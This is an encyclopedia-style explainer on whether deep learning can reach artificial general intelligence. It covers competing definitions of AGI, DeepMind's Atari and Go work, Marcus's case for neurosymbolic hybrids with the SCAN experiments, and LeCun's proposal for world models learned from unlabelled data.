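# Is deep learning enough for artificial general intelligence? The dispute over unsupervised learning, hybrid systems and brain-inspired designs

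## What narrow and general mean, and where the dispute began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of competence of a human being. Narrow AI is competent only at the task, or small family of tasks, it was built or trained for. Researchers have argued since about 2016 over whether deep learning, the technique behind most of the prominent AI systems of the past decade, can lead from narrow AI to AGI. Critics hold that it also needs better learning from unlabelled data, explicit symbols and rules, or principles taken from the brain. Others think that general learning methods will reach AGI with more data, computation and practice, and some think that AGI has already arrived. Definitions of AGI differ widely, so two people can agree about what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is general.

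### How deep learning works

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process, often millions of times. The kinds of learning differ in where the measure of error comes from.

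In supervised learning, people provide the right answers. An engineer collects photographs of cats and dogs, labels each one, and trains the network until its outputs match the labels. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. Given the same photographs, a program might sort them into groups of similar images, and one group might consist mostly of cats. Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which one part of the data serves as the answer for another part. For example, a network might see "the cat chased the" and guess the next word, and its guess is then compared with the actual word, "mouse". Almost any text can be used for this kind of training because nobody has to label it.

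In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, from rewards instead of correct answers. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. A player guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. A player who doesn't know whether the coins are fair has to find out by playing, and should change the guess if the results point to a bias. In this game the reward comes immediately, but in harder problems thousands of time steps can separate an action from its reward, as *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) points out. The learner must then work out which earlier action led to the reward.

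### Go and Atari

AlphaGo, the program that the London laboratory DeepMind used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, combined supervised and reinforcement learning. Its networks learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. It was narrow because it could process only Go. Its input was a position on a 19-by-19 board, and its output was a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. Legg and Hutter had made a similar point nine years earlier about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, they argued, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

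DeepMind's work on video games for the Atari 2600 console looked more general. Mnih and colleagues built a deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play from the screen image and the score alone. The network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and produced one number for each action the game allowed. That number, Q, was an estimate of the total future reward after taking the action, and the program usually took the action with the highest estimate. To improve the estimates, training used a consistency condition known as the Bellman equation:

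Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action in a given situation should equal the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation, discounted because it lies in the future. Training adjusted the weights to reduce any difference between the action's estimated value and this sum. The method used the same architecture and settings for all seven games the team tried, and it beat earlier learning programs on six and a human expert on three.

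The method was general across these games, but a network trained for one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, so researchers trained a new network for each. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), also at DeepMind, trained a single DQN on several games at once and found that it generally performed worse than networks trained on one game. They suspected interference between the strategies for different games, differences in the scale of the scores, and the instability of this kind of learning. They got better results by training ten specialists, then training one larger network to copy all ten. The copy reached 89.3% of the specialists' performance on average, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. It still needed a label to identify the game and a separate output layer for each, so an eleventh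 game would have required another output layer and more training.

### Breadth and level of ability

AlphaGo could be both narrow and extremely good because breadth and level of ability are independent. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives two opposite examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, networks trained to predict text, were general but weak, since people could ask them about almost any subject but they were barely articulate.

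Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, turned the two dimensions into a grid. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, count a system as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including the learning of new skills. Some of their placements, as of January 2024, were these:

| Level | Comparison with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
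| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none yet |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet |

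The calculator sits outside these rows, at level zero, because Morris and colleagues do not regard it as AI at all.

### Five definitions and one system

Morris and colleagues remark that 100 AI experts would probably give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. The main definitions differ in whether they are based on performance, learning, economic usefulness or resemblance to the human range of abilities.

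For Legg and Hutter, intelligence is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version imagines an agent π, meaning anything that chooses actions, in an environment μ, meaning anything that responds with observations and rewards. The agent can expect to collect a total reward V between 0 and 1. Its "universal intelligence" is a weighted sum over all the environments that a computer program could describe:

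Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. Deep Blue does superbly in one environment, but that environment is fairly complex and so has little weight, and Deep Blue does badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can exploit simple regularities in many environments. The formula captures breadth very well, but nobody can compute K in general, so it is a theoretical ideal rather than a practical test. It also doesn't set a score at which AGI begins. Legg and Hutter even leave open whether a human would score especially high, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

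*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejects skill itself as the measure because engineers can produce any level of skill at a given task with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, whether or not the system could handle a different task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, but a chess program's strength may instead reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. A classifier needs only local generalization to recognise new photographs of cats and dogs, while a robot would need broad generalization to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.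 People show extreme generalization when they handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before. Chollet placed the machine learning of 2019 at the local stage.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues agree that this provides a way to measure progress, but object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price, and that law and custom can prevent a capable system from being used for paid work. Their own levels are based on what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has deployed it. The levels require the ability to learn new tasks, but not a body. A later framework from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that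 an AGI should match.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also start from human psychology. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists derived from a century of cognitive tests, and give each a weight of 10%. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging because a high score in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

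Whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that year that GPT-4 and its rivals were already AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, perform a wide range of tasks and learn new ones from a few examples. Morris and colleagues accept that these models are broad but would classify that definition as "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level, because a model that is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They match the threshold in OpenAI's charter to "Virtuoso AGI", which no system had reached. Hendrycks and colleagues score GPT-4 at 27%, with zero for on-the-spot reasoning. By Chollet's standard, its many skills prove little by themselves, because it acquired them from far more text than any person could read. Legg and Hutter's measure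 would presumably rank it well above Deep Blue, but would not determine whether it is an AGI.

None of these answers is wrong about GPT-4, but each definition has a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes two opposite weaknesses. Definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's can become so tight, when one kind of puzzle is used as a proxy for it, that it measures aptitude for those puzzles.

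### The criticism of 2016 to 2018

The systems that drew the original complaint were narrow by any of these standards, and the complaint came from people who had built them. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2018 that deep learning was an amazing technology but "definitely not enough to solve AI", and expected to need another half-dozen or dozen breakthroughs of similar size. Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* reproduces the remarks from an interview with the news site TechRepublic. A year later, Chollet wrote that AI systems were brittle, needed a lot of data, and could not cope with situations slightly different from their training or take on new tasks without a lot of help from researchers.

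Critics proposed three remedies. The first was better unsupervised learning. Mnih and colleagues observed that most successful applications of deep learning up to 2013 had needed large amounts of hand-labelled data. A machine that could learn how the world works from unlabelled experience would have a foundation for many tasks. The second was to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, the explicit handling of rules, logic and language. The psychologist Gary Marcus urged this approach, and Hassabis also named it as a goal for DeepMind. The third was to borrow principles from the brain, the only working example of general intelligence available to study. Unlike the Atari networks, people can learn one skill after another without starting afresh each time.

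### Language models and the "AGI era"

Large language models removed the most obvious sign of narrowness, the need to retrain a network for each task. A single trained network could translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Agüera y Arcas argues, in Musser's account, that predicting the next word only appears to be a narrow task, because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. On this view, language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. Evidence from humans does not support this, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in these models.

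On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that AGI had arrived.

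Other researchers disagreed. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His standard is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, which a system could meet while failing at many things children do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the charter, arguing that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation. She also said no definition was stable enough to support the announcement. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited, saw meaningful progress towards generalization but did not call Astra an AGI.

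By then, OpenAI itself was less attached to the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had published new principles in April that put less weight on AGI than the charter did. Altman had also recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Two researchers who had worked on AGI long before the labs adopted the term were also unpersuaded. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what Goertzel could do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach's objection was closer to Chollet's. He said a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better.

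## The case that neural networks need symbols

Supporters of combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning argue that people think by applying rules to variables, which are placeholders for anything of a certain kind. This lets people extend what they learn from a few cases to new ones. They think a network that learns from examples mostly fills in the gaps between those examples. They conclude that a general intelligence needs some machinery for rules and variables, even if much of the rest of it is a neural network.

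### Systematic thought

The cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the argument its classic form in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked the theory that the mind is a network of simple units with adjustable connections. They pointed out that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". The ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others, a property they called systematicity. By contrast, someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase is a separate item.

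Systematicity is easy to explain if sentences have parts. "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" takes a noun phrase on each side, so anyone who has mastered the pattern can build both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the two corresponding thoughts must likewise consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, which gives thoughts something like a grammar. A network might instead have one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "John as the loved", and these would be no more related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle". A mind could then have one without the other, which would leave unexplained why people always have both.

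An older argument for mental grammar relied on the infinite number of sentences that people can supposedly understand. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading advocates of neural networks, had rejected it because people get lost even in short sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity doesn't assume that people can understand infinitely many sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought systematicity held even for animals, and were prepared to bet that few animals could learn to pick out a square larger than a triangle but not a triangle larger than a square.

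They also conceded that a neural network can implement a system of symbols, much as electronic circuits do in a computer. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates. If a network theory cannot explain systematic thought, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematic thought by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one. The second possibility is awkward for psychologists who want to do without symbols, but not for engineers, who would be happy with a network that had learned to implement them. For AI, the important question is whether ordinary training produces such a network.

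### Why a network fails to copy an odd number

Gary Marcus had a simple demonstration that deep learning might not be enough for artificial general intelligence. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes experiments from 1997 in which small networks learned to copy binary numbers, and *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a version with four digits. The network has four input units, one for each digit, a hidden layer and four output units. The training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and the correct output is always the same as the input. All four numbers are even, so they all end in 0.

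After training, the network typically copies even numbers it has not seen, such as 0110 and 1110. But given 1111 (15), it produces 1110 (14). In Marcus's experiments, the networks failed on all the odd numbers.

The reason lies in how training changes the weights. For each connection, the standard method calculates

change in weight = − (learning rate) × (error signal at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

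The last input unit is 0 in every training example, so the product that determines each weight change is also zero, and the unit's connections keep their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit is also 0 in every example, so training pushes that unit towards producing 0 whatever the other digits are. When a 1 appears in the last position, it enters the network through connections that training never adjusted, and the last output unit has been trained only to produce 0. The other three output units have learned to copy, but that doesn't help the last one because each output unit has its own incoming weights. Marcus found that adding hidden units or layers made no difference.

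The network's answer is consistent with the examples, which fit two rules equally well: "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0". People choose the first rule because they assume that all four positions work alike. Engineers can build that assumption into a network by making different positions share the same weights. Convolution, a standard technique in image recognition, does this for locations in a picture, so a network that learns to detect a shape in one corner can detect it in another. Marcus accepts that convolution solves this class of problem but says that the solution is not general, because an engineer has to know in advance which things the network should treat alike.

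A conventional program has no such difficulty. It can contain the instruction "for each position, write the digit that is there", where "position" is a variable. The computer binds the variable to each position in turn and performs the same operation, whether or not a 1 has ever appeared there before. Marcus argues that people have something similar, because they can generalise from so little. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-old infants heard two minutes of made-up syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta", then recognised the same pattern in new syllables. Adults can generalise from a definition alone. Told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, they can immediately work out whether they have one.

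### Ten concerns about deep learning

Marcus listed ten concerns about the deep learning of 2018 and regarded many of them as extensions of the copying problem. Networks needed huge numbers of examples. They transferred poorly to new situations. A successor to DeepMind's first Atari system failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Networks also struggled to infer what was only implicit in a text, and they were easy to fool. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

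Other concerns were about what networks represent. Most language models of the time treated a sentence as a string of words, without an explicit structure of clauses inside clauses. A network could learn that children with larger vocabularies are taller, but had no built-in way to represent that growing up causes both. It was also hard to give a network knowledge that people already had, such as Newton's laws. The remaining practical concerns were that networks were opaque, that they worked best in a world that didn't change much, and that engineers could not easily build larger systems on them with any guarantee of reliability.

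Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but thought AGI would require other tools as well. He compared deep learning to a power screwdriver in a workshop that also needs hammers and wrenches.

### What the critics would add

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues had already proposed several additions based on research in cognitive science. A machine should build causal models of the world, which support explanation, instead of only recognising patterns. Someone who understands why a tower of blocks fell can also say whether it would have stood on a wider base, without seeing that tower built. Learning should start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology, meaning a rough grasp of how objects move and what other people want. A machine should also build new concepts out of old ones and get better at learning as it learns. Lake and colleagues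 hoped to combine neural networks with such structured models, not replace them.

In 2020 Marcus turned similar ideas into a programme of four steps, aimed at "robust" AI, which would apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems as reliably and flexibly as an ordinary adult, without necessarily being superhuman:

1. Build hybrid architectures that combine learning from large amounts of data with operations on variables. Marcus counted AlphaGo as an early example, because it joined neural networks to a tree search.
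2. Give them a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, on top of some built-in understanding of time, space and causality. With general facts about containers and liquids, a machine could work out where the water will leave an unfamiliar kettle.
3. Develop tools that can reason over this knowledge and derive new facts from it.
4. Develop ways to build "cognitive models", running records of who and what is in a situation and how it changes, directly from text or video.

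The best existing example of the third step was CYC, a database of common sense that Doug Lenat and colleagues had been writing by hand, in formal logic, since 1984. CYC could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* believed at each point in the plot. But it could not read the play, so people had to translate the story into logic first. Marcus acknowledged this limitation and that CYC had taken thousands of person-years of work for little commercial return.

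Marcus's evidence that networks lacked cognitive models came largely from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One prompt described someone who had left clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet collected them. When asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". Marcus wrote that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". Later language models, trained on far more text, answer such questions easily. This seriously weakens his prediction that more text wouldn't produce reasoning, although a correct answer doesn't show whether a network used anything like the cognitive models he had in mind.

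### "Jump twice"

The copying networks of 1997 were tiny. To test whether modern networks had the same weakness, Lake and Baroni (2017) created a miniature language called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Its 13 words combine into 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. A person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can understand "jump twice" without being taught it.

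Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, then the leading design for machine translation. One network reads a command word by word and compresses it into a list of numbers, and another turns the list into actions. The researchers tried 180 variants and trained each of them five times from different starting weights. They then varied which commands they left out of the training data. The best variant in each test achieved the following accuracy:

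| Test | Commands missing from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | all commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | all longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | all longer commands that contain "jump" | 1.2% |

The first result shows that the networks had not just memorised commands. A network that Lake and Baroni trained on only 4% of the commands translated about 93% of the rest correctly. In the last two tests, the networks were trained many times on the basic command on its own. The action LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and "jump left", so the networks had plenty of examples of how it combines with other actions, but JUMP appeared only as the translation of the single word "jump". Inside the network, the list of numbers for "run" was close to those for "look"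 and "walk", but the list for "jump" was not close to any other, so the network had no basis for treating "jump" as another verb of the same kind.

The test may have been too strict, since the networks had no evidence that "jump" belonged with "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. With eight of them, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but only gradually and with many more examples than a person would need. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes such generalisation as fuzzy and similarity-based, much as Fodor and Marcus had conjectured.

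Some of the errors were strange. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". The weakness also appeared outside SCAN. An English-to-French network whose training data included 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" could translate only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy". It translated all eight when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which appeared in many training sentences.

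Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) showed in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to. They reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that success at SCAN didn't guarantee success at the reverse. A convolutional network did better on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that its errors were still unsystematic, which suggests that it had not fully mastered any of the rules.

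### The reply of 2023

Six years later, Lake and Baroni, who created SCAN, published the strongest reply to their own result. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) used an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with only about 1.4 million weights and no added components for handling symbols. They changed only the training, following a suggestion from their earlier paper.

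The network trained on 100,000 small languages instead of one fixed language. For each, a program made up new meanings for a handful of words and new rules for combining them. The network received some examples in the new language and an unfamiliar instruction, and training adjusted the weights to bring its response closer to the desired one. Because the meanings changed every time, memorising them didn't help, and the network could reduce its error only by getting better at working out what words mean from a few examples and combining them in new ways. The weights stayed fixed during the final test.

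Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people. The made-up words stood for coloured circles or for things to do with them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one, "dax fep" might mean three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" a blue circle followed by a red one. After 14 examples, people responded correctly to new instructions 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, but this is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in the training data at about the human rate.

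A version of the method had an error rate of 0.22% on the "jump" problem, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network with standard training.

The paper disputes Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion while accepting much of what they said about people. Most human responses followed the rules, although people also relied on habits that sometimes led to mistakes. Lake and Baroni also accept that standard training had failed to produce systematic behaviour on these tests. They reject the idea that the remedy must be built-in symbols, since practice was enough.

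That practice had clear limits. On SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions than those in training, the network got every answer wrong. It also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark that requires translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni explain that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the words and combinations are new, but not for new kinds of task. This is the limit Marcus described with his training space, applied to kinds of task rather than individual examples. A defender of symbols could add that the practice tasks came from a program full of explicit rules. Lake and Baroni also did not test the method on the full complexity of natural language.

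The network might also have learned to manipulate symbols. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Marcus after a debate in 2019 that he expected variants of deep learning to achieve something like symbolic computation by very different means. Marcus replied that nobody could tell from a network's performance whether it was an alternative to symbols or a disguised version of them. Researchers would have to look inside and see whether its parts corresponded to variables and operations. If they did, it would be a victory for both symbols and networks, and if they didn't, a defeat for symbols. This test is fair in principle, but it means that no success by a neural network, however general, could refute Marcus's view by itself.

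### The argument in the age of large language models

In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argues more broadly that deep networks are a poor basis for AGI. Sublime uses the term to mean an agent that surpasses people at every intellectual task. The main premises are that a network has fixed types of input and output, that it must be retrained from scratch if its structure changes, that learning by gradually adjusting weights is incompatible with hard rules, and that existing systems can do only a narrow range of tasks.

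Most of these premises are weaker now than when they were proposed. Language models no longer need a separate network for each task, and many now accept images as well as text. A model may still output only text, but that text can include commands to other software, so the fixed format restricts the model much less than it seems to. Engineers also routinely extend trained models without starting again, for example by attaching a network that processes images and training the connection between the two. Gradual adjustment still needs a smooth measure of error, which a strict yes-or-no rule doesn't provide, but a trained network can write a program or a formal proof and leave the strict rules to ordinary software. Even in 2024 this premise was doubtful, since Sublime's own account of AlphaGo describes it as a hybrid of a neural network and a tree search.

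Sublime also argues that AI systems cannot improve indefinitely by training themselves, because a network of a given design eventually gains less from each round of practice, until it stops improving. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how good the network can get before it stops. AlphaGo Zero, one of Sublime's examples, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and after 40 days no human player could match it. Developers can also build a larger network when the old one stops improving. Sublime's objection that networks need enormous quantities of data has held up better.

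Belle and Marcus (2026) make the current version of the case in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They reject the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need", meaning that larger networks with more data and computation will be enough, and point to persistent difficulties in getting large models to reason reliably with symbols. They describe neurosymbolic AI as a "broad church" with many ways of combining neural networks and symbols, and call it the most promising path to systems that both recognise patterns and reason robustly, especially where people need to understand and trust the results. They emphasise reliability. A model that usually reasons correctly would have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts about what networks can do, but it would still be less reliable than a conventional program, which applies a rule the same way every time.

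## The case that machines must learn how the world works from unlabelled experience

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s and later led AI research at Facebook, agrees with Marcus that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he proposes a different remedy. He thinks machines should learn how the world works mainly by observing it, as infants do. A machine could then predict the results of its actions and plan ahead, without needing labelled examples or extensive trial and error for every new task. His proposal still uses deep learning but changes what networks learn from and what they predict.

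### The cake

According to the news site Synced, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake at the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference. Unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. He was comparing how much information each kind of learning gives the machine. According to the slides of *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), a reward provides a few bits, and only for some samples. A human label provides 10 to 10,000 bits, and the missing part of a video provides millions.

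LeCun also quoted an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10^14 connections and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds, so a person would need about 100,000 pieces of data per second to have one for each connection. Only the senses provide that many. The argument works only if a learner needs about as much data as it has connections, which is at best a rough rule.

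Comparisons of learning speed are more direct evidence. In *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (2019), LeCun cited a reinforcement learner that needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to get as good at Atari games as people get in 15 minutes. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because, LeCun argues, the teenager already knows how objects move. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, write that infants learn between the second and sixth month that hidden objects still exist, and start to understand gravity and inertia at around ten months, almost entirely from observation.

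By 2019, LeCun had relabelled the base of the cake "self-supervised learning". He said that filling in missing parts worked "great" for text but only "so-so" for images. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word, soon showed how well the method could work for text. Developers then added smaller amounts of supervised and reinforcement learning, much as in LeCun's cake. LeCun was therefore largely right about the method. Researchers still dispute whether text is enough to learn from, and whether predicting raw data also works for images and video.

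### A text collection and a child's eyes

LeCun argues that text is not enough by comparing the data used to train a language model with what a four-year-old has seen. The version in his lecture *World Models* (2026) is:

Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 trillion bytes

Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 115 trillion bytes

A token is a word or a piece of one. The rate of 2 million bytes per second comes from assuming that the optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. A person would need about 400,000 years to read the text at nine hours a day, yet the child has received slightly more data in four years.

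One objection is that the number of raw bytes a child receives does not measure how much the child learns. A child's view hardly changes from one moment to the next, and many of the changes, such as flickering leaves, teach the child very little. The sentence "Unsupported objects fall" is about 24 bytes long and summarises many hours of watching. People born blind receive almost none of the visual data in the calculation, but they still learn that objects persist, fall and get in each other's way. In his 2017 slides, LeCun included a similar caveat, calling the millions of bits in a video "unreliable bits".

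Repetition in the data is partly useful, because a learner can predict one part of its input from another only if the two are related. But the calculation supports a narrower claim than LeCun draws from it. It shows that there is a vast supply of unlabelled data outside text, some of which covers things people rarely write down, such as how a wet plate slips in the hand, but it leaves open how much of this data a machine needs.

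### Why predicted images blur

If predicting the next word works so well, the natural extension is to predict the next frame of a video. The main technical difficulty, according to the abstract of LeCun's 2016 talk, *Predictive Learning*, is that the world is only partly predictable.

Suppose a ball is balanced on a ridge and is equally likely to fall to the left or to the right. Take just two pixels, one on each side, and give a pixel the value 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it isn't. The next frame will be either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A network that predicts a single frame and tries to reduce its squared error can commit to one side or hedge:

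Forecast (1, 0): expected error = ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

Forecast (½, ½): expected error = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the possible outcomes. If a ball in a video is equally likely to go left or right, a network trained to minimise this error will tend to predict a faint ball on both sides. That picture can never occur, but its expected error is half that of a picture with the ball on one side. For a whole video frame, the average is a blur. LeCun's 2019 lecture gives the example of PhysNet, a network that predicted how towers of blocks would fall and produced blurry images when the outcome was uncertain.

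A language model avoids this problem because it can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. Dawid and LeCun argue that this is possible because a dictionary is a limited list, whereas nobody can list every possible video frame. Even a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size that DeepMind's Atari network used, has 256^7056 possible versions, a number with about 17,000 digits. But the same argument would apply to text, since there are also far too many possible hundred-word passages to list, and language models handle these by predicting one word at a time.

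Some generative methods produce sharp images. A network can take an extra input, called a latent variable, and produce a different future for each value of it. In 2017 LeCun called one such method, generative adversarial networks, "extremely promising". It trains one network to generate images from random numbers and another to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, now produce sharp and realistic video. The blur is therefore a problem for networks that make a single prediction, not for generative models in general.

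LeCun's other objection applies even when the generated images are sharp. A model that generates every pixel has to devote much of its capacity to details that it can't predict and that usually don't matter. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A robot crossing the field needs to know about rocks and ditches but can ignore the grass.

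### The architecture of 2022

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a design for a complete agent built around a world model. It has six modules, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* and the notes by Dawid and LeCun describe:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- **The world model** fills in what perception has missed and predicts what would happen after various actions.
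- **The cost module** calculates how undesirable a state is. One part is fixed in advance and covers basic needs such as hunger and pain. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
- **Short-term memory** stores past and predicted states with their costs.
- **The actor** proposes actions and looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

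Every module is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change anywhere in the system would affect the final cost. Standard deep learning methods can then train the modules and improve a planned sequence of actions. Logical rules are not differentiable, which is one reason LeCun does not build on them. The design uses a single world model for all tasks, so knowledge gained in one task is available in others. In *From language models to world models*, an overview for the French data-protection regulator, Chatellier (2026) quotes LeCun as calling the design and training of the world model the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades.

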